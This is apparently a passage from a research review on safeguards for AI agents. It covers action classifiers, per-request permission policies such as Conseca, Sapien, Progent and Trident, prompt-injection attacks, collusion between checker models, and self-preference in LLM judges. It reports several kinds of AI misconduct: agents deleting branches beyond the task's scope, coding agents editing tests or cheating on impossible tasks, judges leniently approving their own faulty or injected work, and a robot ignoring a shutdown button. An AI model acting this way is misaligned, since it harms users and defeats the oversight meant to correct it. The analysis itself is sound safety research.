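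| Information given to the checker | Misses with the original request | Misses with the permitted scope stated |
|---|---|---|
| Request and tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| Request, tool calls and command results | 62% | 2% |
| All of these and the current details of each target | 59% | 1% |

With the original requests, the extra facts lowered false blocks from 25 to 16 per cent but did not reduce misses. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague doesn't help a checker that has not been told whether colleagues' files are off limits. Once the request included that rule, the same facts helped. Commands that cancel a job often contain only its number, so a checker needs earlier results to find out whose job it is. With the rule in the request, the models missed 60 per cent of the out-of-scope cancellations without those results and 4 per cent with them.

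Using a stronger model did not solve the problem. With it, Codex approved 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, compared with 77 with the usual model, and Qwen Code's results barely changed. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict on anything that reached the second stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block.

### What the two translators should share

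Both translators need the user's exact words and any rule about the scope of the task. Sharing a rule makes their errors more alike, but an accurate rule prevents far more errors than it causes them to share. When Yang, Zhou and colleagues added the scope to the requests and reran the 128 tasks with each of the three agents, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. These scope statements came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. An inaccurate statement would mislead both translators.

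The user's words should reach the constraint translator without passing through the goal translator. When Claude Code's main agent hands part of a task to a subagent, its instruction appears where a user's message would normally be. If the main agent had misread the user's request, the misreading would therefore look like a request from the user. For this reason, Anthropic has the classifier check the instruction before the subagent starts, while the original request is still available for comparison. Summarizing can also lose the user's words. Claude Code shortens the earlier conversation in a long session, and Anthropic warns that this can remove a message such as "don't push", so that the prohibition is no longer in the classifier's input.

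Facts about the environment are worth sharing with the constraint translator if they come from a source that what the agent has read cannot influence. Before running a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether any exists and passes the answer to the classifier. Anthropic added this kind of information, including whether a repository is public, after the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on such attacks then fell from 12 to 7 per cent. A direct lookup could likewise supply a job's owner without exposing the classifier to everything else the agent has read.

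The constraint translator should not see the goal, the plan or the agent's explanations until its constraints are final. The experiments with code support this order, and the failure of the two-stage prompt suggests that the translator should not be allowed to revise its constraints afterwards. A classifier that judges actions as they arise can follow this advice only in part, because it has to see the command, and a command that deletes branches on the server already shows how the agent understood the request. Writing the constraints before the agent starts avoids that influence, but the translator then has to anticipate which actions the task will need without seeing the agent's plan.

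## Agents whose permissions are written by a separate model

A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, but an agent's job changes with every request. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give the example "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". On GitLab, a website where programmers store code and discuss problems with it, the agent needs only to open that issue and comment on it. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything there.

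Nobody can write an agent's permissions in advance for every possible request, so several research groups have a language model write a permission policy for each request before the agent starts. That model is a constraint translator, and in most of these systems it is never given the agent's plan.

### Conseca

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) describe Conseca, an early system of this kind that they built at Google. Its policy generator receives the user's request, the documentation of the agent's tools, and "trusted context", which is information the developer believes no outsider can tamper with. In their prototype, an assistant that handled files and email on a Linux computer, the trusted context included email addresses, usernames, file and folder names, and the date, but not the contents of any email or file. For each command, the generator writes whether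 the agent may use it, a pattern that its arguments must match, and a reason in plain language.

In their example, a user called Alice asks the agent to "Get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent". The resulting policy lets the agent send an email only if the sender is Alice, the recipient's address is at work.com and the subject contains the word "urgent". It forbids deleting email, because the task doesn't require it.

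Writing even this short policy requires interpreting the request. An email with the subject "Server down" may well be urgent, but the policy would block a reply that kept that subject line because it lacks the required word. The stated reason also limits recipients to listed work users, whereas the pattern accepts any address at work.com. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, possibly automated ones, to check that the reasons match the patterns. Developers can also ask users to approve a policy before the agent starts.

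An ordinary program, not a language model, enforces the permissions. It compares each command with the patterns and blocks any that don't match, so text in an email can't get a blocked command through. The agent receives the reason for each refusal and can try something else.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the prototype on 20 tasks, five times each. The agent completed 14.0 tasks on average without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none under a fixed policy that banned every change. The agent completed fewer tasks with Conseca than without a policy because Conseca's policies forbade steps that were not strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary into it, and the simple agent could not find another way.

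A further test added an email from an employee asking for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the inbox. Conseca allowed forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. This is encouraging, but the trial was small and used one planted email, and the paper describes its results as preliminary.

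### Sapien and the refund

A Conseca policy checks each action separately, so it can't express a rule that depends on what the agent has learned during the task. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that can, and Tsai and Bagdasarian are among its designers. A Sapien policy specifies which sequences of actions are permitted. It can require one action before another, offer a choice of actions, allow repetition, or let two subtasks overlap. It can also store the result of one action and check later actions against it. Sapien's generator receives only the request and the tool documentation, which is less than Conseca's generator receives.

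Their main example is the request to "refund the person who sent me money last week". The agent needs one tool that lists transactions and another that sends money. A simple allow-list, which names the permitted tools and leaves their arguments open, has to include both, and the agent could then send any amount to any account. The generator can't fix the recipient in advance either, because it doesn't know who sent the money. In simplified form, a Sapien policy for the refund could be

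list_transactions → send_money (to: a sender in last week's transactions; amount: what that sender paid).

The system blocks every payment until the agent has listed the transactions. It then allows one payment that matches the stored list. Suppose Dana sent the user £40 last week, Omar sent £25, and the user means Dana.

| Action the agent attempts | Allow-list | Sapien policy |
|---|---|---|
| Email the transactions to someone | Blocked | Blocked |
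| Pay £40 to an account not on the list | Allowed | Blocked |
| Pay Dana £400 | Allowed | Blocked |
| Pay Dana £40 a second time | Allowed | Blocked |
| Pay Omar £25 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pay Dana £40 | Allowed | Allowed |

The policy allows the payment to Omar because the request fits him as well as it fits Dana. The generator also has to choose dates for "last week", which can mean the last seven days or the previous calendar week. If the generator and the agent choose the same wrong dates, the policy may approve a refund to the wrong person and block a refund to the right one.

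Some requests barely specify the actions involved, such as "Do the tasks on my TODO list" followed by a web address. The generator then leaves a gap in the policy and fills it after the agent fetches the list. Tiffany and colleagues argue that this is still faithful to the user, who has in effect made the page part of the request. For properties that code can't check, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, the policy can include a yes-or-no question for a language model, whose answer can only make the policy stricter.

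### What Sapien blocks and what it costs

Tiffany and colleagues used two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks in office work, messaging, travel and banking, and Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks across 32 applications. For the security tests, they assumed that an attacker already had full control of the agent and checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of actions that would achieve the attacker's goal. For comparison, they also had a language model write an allow-list for each request.

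| | No policy | Allow-list | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks ruled out, AgentDojo | 0% | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Attacks ruled out, Toolathlon | 0% | 32% | 65% |
| Extra tasks failed, AgentDojo (of 97) | – | 0–2 | 1–5 |
| Average time per task, AgentDojo | 12–62 s | 30–62 s | 66–144 s |
| Average time per task, Toolathlon | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |

The ranges cover four models, but the Toolathlon figures cover only Gemini 3.8 Flash. On a sample of 20 Toolathlon tasks, the four models together completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without a policy.

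Sapien's lead over the allow-list is largest on Toolathlon, where the researchers wrote the attackers' goals themselves and aimed them at tools that the task needed. An allow-list can't block these attacks without also blocking the task. The comparison also favours Sapien slightly because its generator makes a second call to correct its first draft, while the allow-list generator makes only one.

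Writing the policy took 148 seconds on an average Toolathlon task, but the whole task took only 131 seconds longer than without a policy. The agent needed fewer steps, apparently because the policy showed it what order to work in. On AgentDojo's short tasks, writing the policy took about two thirds of the total time.

Tasks often failed because the generator had not seen the data. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", which the request used, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". Other policies left out a lookup tool that the agent needed. On Toolathlon, agents got past 84 per cent of blocks within one retry. On AgentDojo, agents followed only 17 of 54 blocks with an allowed action, because the blocked step was usually the payment or message that the task was for.

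The earlier formula for the harm from false blocks roughly shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose one request in a hundred would otherwise end in a harmful action, and Sapien stops 94 per cent of these. Losing 1 to 5 tasks in 97 is then worthwhile if the harm is at least 2 to 6.5 times as bad as a failed task, ignoring the extra time. A wrongly sent payment or a deleted branch would often be that bad.

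### Designs that differ in what the policy writer sees

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change while the agent works. A language model writes the first version from the request and the list of tools, then reads the results of the agent's actions and proposes updates. An automatic solver checks whether each update would permit anything that the current policy does not. Updates that would do so need approval, and the system applies the rest at once. On AgentDojo, only 6 per cent of updates needed approval. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, and every update approved, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. The first version of the policy alone reduced that share to 2.5 per cent.

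The drawback of updating is that the policy writer reads text that outsiders may have written. *Trident* (2026) describes a stricter design with three language models. A planner chooses the actions but never reads outside text, a second model reads that text but can't act, and a third writes the policy. The policy model sees the request, an administrator's standing limits and the tool definitions, but never the planner's proposals, because anything that influenced the planner could then influence the policy too. If the planner proposes an action that the policy doesn't cover, the system asks the user instead of the policy model.

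*Trident* also reports a test on 45 new tasks, in nearly all of which part of the plan depends on outside content. When a careless user granted every request for approval, 7 to 42 per cent of attacks on Progent succeeded, depending on the model, compared with 3 to 5 per cent of attacks on Trident. Trident also completed more of the tasks under attack (54 to 74 per cent, compared with 34 to 69 per cent for Progent). But Trident's developers created the benchmark. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from isolating the policy writer, because Trident differs from Progent in other ways, such as hiding outside text from the planner.

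*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the safeguards for a commercial product, the agent in Google's web browser. This design is less strict about what information reaches the checker. For each task, a gating function determines which websites the agent may use, and a separate model called the User Alignment Critic can veto individual actions. Neither reads untrusted web pages. But the gating function evaluates websites that the agent's planner proposes, and the critic receives a description of each proposed action, much as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode receives each command. If the planner has misread the request, its proposals already reflect the mistake. Parker gives no figures for how often either component catches an error.

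### Separate context is not a separate model

All these systems keep some information away from the component that writes or applies the constraints. Far fewer use a different model for it.

| System | Information available to the constraint component | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Conseca | Request, tool documentation, trusted context | Apparently Gemini 1.5 Pro in both roles |
| Sapien | Request and tool documentation, plus any source the user delegates to | The same model in both roles |
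| Progent | Request and tools at first, results of actions later | GPT-4o in both roles in the main test, different models in two others |
| Trident | Request, administrator's limits, tool definitions | The same model in every role |
| Chrome's critic | Description of each proposed action, user's stated goal | A separate model, but both are Gemini models |

Giving the policy writer a separate context protects well against errors that arise after the user makes the request. An agent may come across a planted instruction, lose track of a long task, or improvise when a tool fails. The policy writer has seen none of this, so there is no reason to expect its policy to be unusually weak on the requests where it happens. Tiffany and colleagues add that writing a policy is a short, well-defined job, so a model has less opportunity to drift than in a task with dozens of steps.

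A policy may fail to catch a misreading of the request, because the policy writer reads the same words as the agent. If it is also the same model, it will tend to read them in the same way. Suppose that, without a policy, half of an agent's harmful errors would come from misreading the request and half from something that happened later, and that the policy stops 80 per cent of the later errors. For misreadings, assume the catch rates that Chen's correlations implied earlier, which were 16 per cent for a second call to the same model and 46 per cent for a call to a different one. The policy would then stop 48 per cent of all the harm if the same model wrote it, and 63 per cent if a different model did. On a benchmark that contained only planted instructions, it would score 80 per cent in both cases.

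Most existing benchmarks test agents whose permissions are written by a separate model. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, found that nearly all of them treat the threat as an agent that misbehaves because of planted instructions or hallucination. Sapien's security tests assume that the agent is fully hijacked but that the policy generator does its job faithfully. They do count overly loose policies, which accounted for 16 per cent of the successful attacks on Toolathlon. They can't count a policy that fits the words of the request but not what the user meant, because the benchmark's designers decided in advance what each request means.

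*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the same point about strict enforcement in general. The guarantees of enforcement hold only if the policy is correct, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to check a policy against a request in ordinary language.

Shi and colleagues tested different models as the agent and the policy writer. They first kept GPT-4o as the agent and varied the policy writer. Fewer than 5 per cent of attacks succeeded with any policy writer, and about 1 per cent with the best. None of these pairs did noticeably better than GPT-4o in both roles, where 1.0 per cent of attacks succeeded. They then kept GPT-4o as the policy writer and varied the agent. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, for example, successful attacks fell from 6.8 to 0.5 per cent.

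These results show that one company's model can write workable policies for another's, but not whether a second model catches more misreadings. Shi and colleagues measured how many attacks succeeded and how many of the users' tasks the agents completed, but did not count misreadings separately. They also assumed that the user's request was harmless and the first policy accurate. A planted instruction reaches the agent but not the model that writes the first policy, so similar habits in the two models matter little at that stage. Sapien's tests always changed both models together, so they can't settle the question either. A suitable test would give same-model and mixed pairs ambiguous requests whose intended meaning is known, and compare how often each kind of pair allows an action based on a misreading.

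There is some reason to hope that the same model can judge an action differently when it has a different job. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to carry out a list of tasks from an email, including sending a reply. The model that wrote the allow-list blocked sending email, on the grounds that the user had not asked for it and that it could leak data. The block was a mistake, but the same caution could protect the programmer's server, which the instruction to "clean up old branches" doesn't mention either. This is only one case, so it doesn't show how common such differences are.

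Sapien also passes information in the other direction. Before the agent starts, it receives the policy and the generator's reasons, which help it plan permitted actions. If the policy is right, this does no harm and may correct a misreading. But if the policy wrongly allows deletion on the server, the agent may take that as a hint about what the user wants. Suppose the policy is inadequate for 20 per cent of requests and the agent independently misreads 10 per cent. Both then fail on 2 per cent of requests. If seeing an inadequate policy raises the agent's misreading rate to 20 per cent on those requests, both fail on 4 per cent. Tiffany and colleagues didn't measure this effect. A developer could avoid it by showing the agent only the reasons for particular refusals, though the agent would probably be refused more often.

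### The branch request

Suppose a system like Sapien handles "clean up old branches", and the agent has separate tools for listing branches, deleting a local branch and deleting a branch on the server. The generator receives the request and the documentation for all three tools, but neither includes the fact that colleagues use the server. It may write a policy that allows only local deletion, or one that allows both kinds. Either policy could require the agent to list the branches first and delete only those with no commit in 90 days.

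| What the agent attempts | Cause | Policy allows local deletion only | Policy allows both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending files to an outside address | Instruction planted in a branch's description | Blocked | Blocked |
| Deleting a branch that someone changed yesterday | Drift during a long task | Blocked | Blocked |
| Changing the project's settings after a deletion fails | Improvisation | Blocked | Blocked |
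| Deleting a colleague's old branch on the server | Misreading of "branches" | Blocked | Allowed |
| Deleting a local branch, untouched for 100 days, that the programmer still needs | Misreading of "old" | Allowed | Allowed |

Both policies stop the first three errors. The fourth error occurred in the original incident, and the outcome depends on whether the generator made the same mistake as the agent. Both policies allow the last action because they are based on the same guess about what "old" means.

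Real coding agents often have a general tool that runs any command, instead of one tool for each operation. Tiffany and colleagues warn that policies become much harder to write for such tools, because the effect of a call is hidden in text or code. To protect the server, a generator would have to recognise every command that can delete a branch there.

Conseca's trusted context could help with the misreading. If the developer included the fact that five people use the server, the generator might write a policy that leaves the server alone. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that more context makes policies more accurate but gives an outsider more ways to influence them. They also list the generator's limited understanding of a user's preferences as a fundamental limit on the design. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly identifies preferences, which a system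 can predict or ask for, as information that task descriptions leave out.

When a vague request allows several valid actions, Sapien's policy permits all of them. Tiffany and colleagues give the examples of "handle my inbox", and "reply to Bob" when the inbox contains emails from two Bobs. This avoids false blocks, but the generator may correctly identify "branches" as ambiguous and still allow deletion on the server. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a later version could detect such requests and ask the user before writing a policy. Shi and colleagues also warn that an ambiguous task can lead Progent to permit more than the task needs.

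Tiffany and colleagues also exclude mistakes by the user. If someone asks the agent to delete the wrong file, the deletion is within the request, so Sapien has no basis for blocking it. Suppose the programmer had typed "delete old branches here and on the server", forgetting that colleagues still needed theirs. An accurate policy would allow the deletions, and using a different model to write the policy would not help, because both translators would have interpreted the request correctly.

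## Separation of duties and the risk of collusion

Two translators can have a shared interest as well as make the same mistake. Organisations have long divided sensitive jobs between people in case one of them profits from breaking the rules. This practice, called separation of duties, works partly because of what people stand to gain or lose, so it may be a weaker argument for using two translators than it seems.

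### Two people and one payment

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a version of separation of duties for computers, called separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one because different programs, organisations or people can hold the keys, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to expose what the lock protects. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command.

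Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, took separation of duties from accounting. When a company buys something, one person authorises the order, another records the arrival of the goods, another records the invoice and another authorises the payment. Someone who controlled all four steps could pay an invented supplier for goods that never came.

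Separation of duties is control AC-5 in SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. The version reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties* requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, and to set access rights to match. According to the guidance in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, this reduces the risk that someone acts maliciously without an accomplice, and staff who administer access should not also administer audits. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes the catalogue, is drafting versions of its controls for AI and plans to cover both single agents and systems of several agents.

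Suppose a clerk requests payments and a manager approves them. A clerk who wants to pay a friend's account has to deceive the manager or recruit one. If one manager in a hundred would collude and the firm assigns managers at random, the clerk has a 1 per cent chance of getting a willing one. A clerk who can choose among 20 managers, and knows them well, has an 18 per cent chance of finding one. Clark and Wilson recommend random assignment for this reason.

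A manager can deter fraud by checking only some payments. Suppose a false payment would bring the clerk £5,000, detection would cost the clerk £100,000 in lost earnings, and the manager checks one payment in ten. The clerk's expected loss is £10,000 and the expected gain £4,500, so a clerk who compares the two stays honest. But the prospect of a check does little to prevent honest mistakes, such as typing £52,000 for £25,000, and the checks catch only a tenth of them. Even a check misses a wrong payment if the manager compares it with the clerk's own summary instead of the invoice.

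Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for requiring two keys covers accidents, which include honestly misreading a user's request. But the second keyholder can catch a misreading only by comparing the action with what the user asked for. In Anthropic's study, paid testers acted as second keyholders, but they rarely checked the commands and approved most of the dangerous ones.

### Who gains from loose constraints

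A component that writes both the goal and the constraints can make the goal easier to reach by loosening the constraints. It might do this to pursue an aim of its own, but it could also learn to do it from training alone. If the developer rewards it for finished tasks, training will strengthen the habits that lead to finished tasks, including writing permissive constraints.

The earlier figures show how strong this pressure could be. In that example, the goal translator misreads 100 of 1,000 requests. Strict constraints catch 80 per cent of the misreadings and block 5 per cent of the correct tasks, while loose constraints catch 20 per cent and block 1 per cent.

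| Per 1,000 requests | Strict constraints | Loose constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tasks that go ahead | 855 | 891 |
| Harmful actions that go ahead | 20 | 80 |
| Total that reach the written goal | 875 | 971 |

A program that checks only whether the agent reached the written goal would score the loose constraints 96 tasks higher, and 60 of those 96 tasks are harmful. To reverse that ranking, the score would have to fall by more than 0.6 of a finished task for each harmful action. This requires a way of recognising harm that does not depend on the misread goal.

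Some evidence of this pressure comes from coding agents. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification. Agents that could edit the tests often did so, against instructions. Making the tests read-only prevented this, but not every other shortcut. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that newer models still take shortcuts on the benchmark's simpler half. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7 per cent of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 on 2.8 per cent and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7 per cent. None of them cheated by editing the tests.

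In Ghosh's results, a clear rule reduced Sonnet's cheating at least as much as the prospect of a check. On 60 of the tasks, Sonnet cheated 22 times by default, 8 times after a notice that an AI reviewer would check the transcript, and once after a plain instruction not to take the shortcut.

Ordinary software projects give a weaker hint. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that 36 per cent of coding agents' changes to tests added mocks, compared with 26 per cent of other test changes. A mock is a stand-in for part of the program, and a test that relies on one proves little if the stand-in behaves differently from the real part. These agents often write both the program and its tests. But we can't tell from these figures why they use mocks, which also have legitimate uses.

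Separating the goal translator from the constraint translator removes the incentive to let a bad task through if the goal translator cannot edit the constraints and the constraint translator gains nothing from the task going ahead. Separation does not help if the developer rewards both for finished tasks, just as a manager who earns a commission on every payment is a poor check on the clerk. Using one model for both roles can also undo the separation, because the roles share parameters and training the model to finish tasks may change how it writes constraints.

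If the developer rewards the constraint translator only for preventing harm, it can score perfectly by forbidding everything, so the reward has to count false blocks as well as harmful actions. Someone or something other than the translator should decide which actions were harmful, much as AC-5 keeps auditing separate from the people who control access. If the translator graded its own results, it would count any misreading it shared with the component that specifies the goal as a success.

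A developer can even select for loose constraints without training anything. Users complain at once when a constraint wrongly blocks an action, but when a loose constraint lets an agent delete a branch, weeks may pass before a colleague looks for it. A developer who tries several constraint translators and keeps the one with the fewest complaints will therefore tend to keep a permissive one. No one seems to have run an experiment that trains goal and constraint translators under different rewards, so the size of all these effects is unknown.

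### Shared error, leniency and collusion

Suppose the goal translator has misread "clean up old branches", and the constraints allow the agent to delete branches on the server. At least three explanations are possible, and the user sees the same result whichever is true.

| Explanation | Why the constraints allow the deletion | How a developer could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error | The constraint translator also thinks the programmer meant the server | It allows the deletion even if it has never seen the goal |
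| Leniency | The constraint translator judges its own work, or work like its own, less strictly | It objects to the same deletion in a fresh conversation |
| Collusion | The constraint translator recognises the harm but cooperates with the goal translator for a common end | Its verdict depends on what it expects the goal translator to do |

When a judge makes the same mistake as the model it evaluates, the result can easily look like leniency. A judge that prefers its own wrong answer to a better one may be favouring itself, or it may be unable to tell which is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, distinguished these explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses the replacement just as often, self-preference can't be the reason.

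Across reproductions of four earlier studies, difficulty in judging accounted for an average of 89.6 per cent of the apparent self-preference. On reading questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5 per cent chance of winning, compared with about 41 per cent for other models' wrong answers. Some bias remained after accounting for this difficulty. On open-ended questions, Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers a 43.5 per cent chance of winning, 22.9 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers.

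*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that harmful self-preference persists mainly when the judge does badly on the task itself. A translator that has misread a request is in that position. But a judge is also least able to recognise a good answer on tasks it does badly, so part of this effect is probably shared error too.

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from an experiment that changed only where an action appeared. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate actions such as code changes. In one condition, the user presented the action in a fresh conversation. In the others, the action was already in the model's own part of the conversation, as if the model had just taken it.

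When a model rated code changes in a fresh conversation, it rated a randomly chosen working change above a randomly chosen faulty one 99 per cent of the time. This fell to 92 per cent when the model rated its own code in a later turn, and to 89 per cent when it wrote and rated the code in a single response. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a planted instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, and at 0 after its own turn. Giving a model more room to reason did not reliably help.

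The effect was much weaker, and often absent, when a different model had written the code. A developer who tests a checker on stored examples could therefore overestimate how well it will judge its own work. Khullar and colleagues used simple prompts and models from 2024 and 2025, so newer models in long tasks may behave differently.

Writing the goal and then the constraints in a single call resembles the condition in which a model wrote and rated code in one response, although writing a constraint differs from giving a rating. Khullar and colleagues say that these failures are relatively easy to avoid by moving the action to a new context. The risk of leniency is therefore a reason to write the constraints in a separate conversation, but it is not a reason to use a separate model.

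It may also matter whether the prompt says who did the work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, choose story ingredients from a fixed list and then score one another's choices. Because the models wrote no text, judges could not recognise anyone's style. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges that used just two neighbouring scores for at least 81 per cent of their ratings on each criterion. But choices labelled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9 out of 7, compared with about 4.5 for those labelled "another language model", regardless of who had made them.

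Khullar and colleagues found a similarly small effect, with stating the author usually moving ratings by no more than half a point out of ten. Both results suggest leaving authorship out of the constraint translator's prompt, but the layout of the conversation matters much more. Strict marking criteria don't fully remove the bias either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference even among judges using a fixed list of criteria, and it was stronger for work that a judge recognised as its own. As noted earlier, judges also tend to favour models similar to themselves.

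Khullar and colleagues call their results "collusion-like failures" in models that are very unlikely to be scheming. So when two components keep approving each other's mistakes, that is weak evidence of scheming, and components may still approve each other's mistakes even if a developer has ruled scheming out.

### Could two translators collude?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that designers can easily prevent collusion, even among systems far more capable than people and even if no single system is trustworthy. Drexler's later adaptation of the argument, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, lists six conditions that make collusion easier. An agent with two translators and a veto meets some of these conditions.

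| Condition that helps collusion | Two translators and a veto |
|---|---|
| Few participants | Met: there are only two |
| Partial cooperation is enough | Not met: a sound goal or an adequate constraint prevents the harm |
| Similar histories and aims | Met if one model fills both roles |
| Free communication | Not met if the constraint translator sees only the request |
| Repeated decisions with visible actions | Mostly not met if each call starts without memory |
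| Everyone knows that these conditions hold | Uncertain: models may learn about common agent designs in training |

Drexler argues that developers have ordinary reasons to create conditions that hinder collusion. Competing proposals improve answers, and varied critics find more errors. Any one of those critics can expose a conspiracy. Narrow channels between components prevent unwanted dependence, and fixed models that handle each problem afresh give stable results. A system with these features can produce trustworthy answers from untrusted components.

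Critics answer that systems can cooperate without communicating. If several very capable systems would all do better by cooperating, each can work out that the others face the same choice. The designer has to anticipate every way they might coordinate, because the systems need to find only one.

Collusion is hardest to prevent between copies of one model. Suppose a designer rewards each of two copies for exposing the other. Each scores 3 if both stay silent and 1 if both expose each other. If only one exposes the other, it scores 4 and the silent one scores 0. A copy therefore scores one point more by exposing the other, whatever the other does. But two copies in the same situation will probably make the same choice, so a copy that takes this into account compares 3 with 1 and stays silent. The designer could give the copies a higher score when both expose each other than when both stay silent,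 but that works only if the designer controls everything the copies are trying to achieve.

The goal translator and the constraint translator have to serve the same user, so their aims must overlap. Directly opposed aims would leave them nothing to gain from cooperating, but a constraint translator that gained whenever the goal translator lost would block good tasks along with bad ones.

Drexler's argument is therefore weakest when there are only two components. Some people who accept it for large and varied groups still expect a pair of sufficiently capable systems to collude. For current translators, collusion is the least supported of the three explanations. Experiments have found many cases of shared errors and leniency. A constraint translator that receives one request, keeps no memory and never reads the goal also has little opportunity to coordinate.

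If a developer is still worried about collusion, most of the precautions are ones that separation already calls for, such as separate contexts, separate rewards and different models. The developer could also adopt Clark and Wilson's random assignment by keeping several constraint models and drawing one at random for each request, so that the goal translator would not be consistently paired with the same one. This would not particularly help with misreadings, because a random draw gives only the average joint-miss rate of the possible pairs, and the best pair would have a lower rate.

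## The case for a single translator

A constraint translator that never reads the goal can't copy mistakes from it, but it also can't use what the goal translator got right. Suppose a programmer types "clean up old branches" because they want a tidier laptop. That purpose determines both what to delete and what to leave alone. A single component that has identified the purpose could write both the goal and the constraints, whereas a second component would have to infer it again, perhaps less accurately.

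### Limits as part of what the user means

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) observes that most reward functions amount to "do this task while not doing these other things". The two parts are hard to tell apart by watching behaviour. Someone who sees a driver take a longer road can't tell whether the driver likes the view or has to avoid the shorter road. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same expert behaviour, so methods that infer constraints generally assume the reward is known.

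The most developed form of this argument is the assistance game. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a human and a robot share one reward function, but only the human knows what it is. The robot assigns a probability to each possible reward function and updates these probabilities based on what the human does. Its uncertainty can make it careful without any separate constraints.

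Suppose an agent is asked to delete branches and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the programmer meant the remote branches as well as the local ones. Deleting the remote branches gains 1 point if the programmer wants it and loses 10 points if not. The expected value of deleting them is 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 10 = −6.7, so the agent deletes only the local branches. The same estimate of what the programmer wants determines both the goal and the limit. If the probability rose above 91 per cent, the agent would delete the remote branches too, which a fixed ban would prevent.

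*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) showed that such an estimate can produce a limit that nobody wrote. In its simulation, a designer writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and forgets that it might meet lava. The robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted only in the places the designer had in mind. None of those places contained lava, so a reward function that penalises lava fits the evidence as well as one that ignores it. The robot plans for the worst reward function that fits, and so avoids the lava. The same caution makes it avoid unfamiliar good things, and the method is unreliable if the robot's list of possible reward functions contains nothing close to the true one.

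Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, add formal support. Let V₀ be the expected cost of doing the task badly, V₁ the expected safety cost and h the limit on V₁. If some policy keeps V₁ strictly below h, the constrained problem is equivalent to choosing the policy that minimises

max [ V₀ + ξ(V₁ − h) ], taken over prices ξ from 0 to M,

where M is high enough. When the policy respects the limit, the worst price is zero and only the task counts. When it breaks the limit, the worst price is M. A constraint is therefore a kind of uncertainty about how much a violation costs. But someone still has to define V₁, and the proof has no bearing on whether that should be the author of V₀.

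### When the single estimate is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined an assistance game in which the robot's reward function has a 10 per cent chance of containing a sign error. The error leads to disaster for half of the human's possible preferences, so a disaster occurs in 5 per cent of games. The human loses 50 points in each disaster, or 2.5 points per game on average, and can never gain more than 2. A shutdown button doesn't help, because a robot with the wrong reward function calculates that it should ignore the button. When Carey hard-coded the robot to obey, the human could earn 0.9 points on average.

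The hard-coded rule works because it doesn't depend on the faulty estimate, and a separately written constraint has the same advantage. But both can fail if the agent can avoid the situations where they apply. In another version of the game, the faulty robot could avoid the situation where the button worked, and the human's average result was negative again.

A defender of assistance games could reply that a well-designed robot would be uncertain about everything that matters. Carey answers that nobody can compute over all possible worlds and values, so real systems will rely on approximations that may contain mistakes. Getting one small module right is easier.

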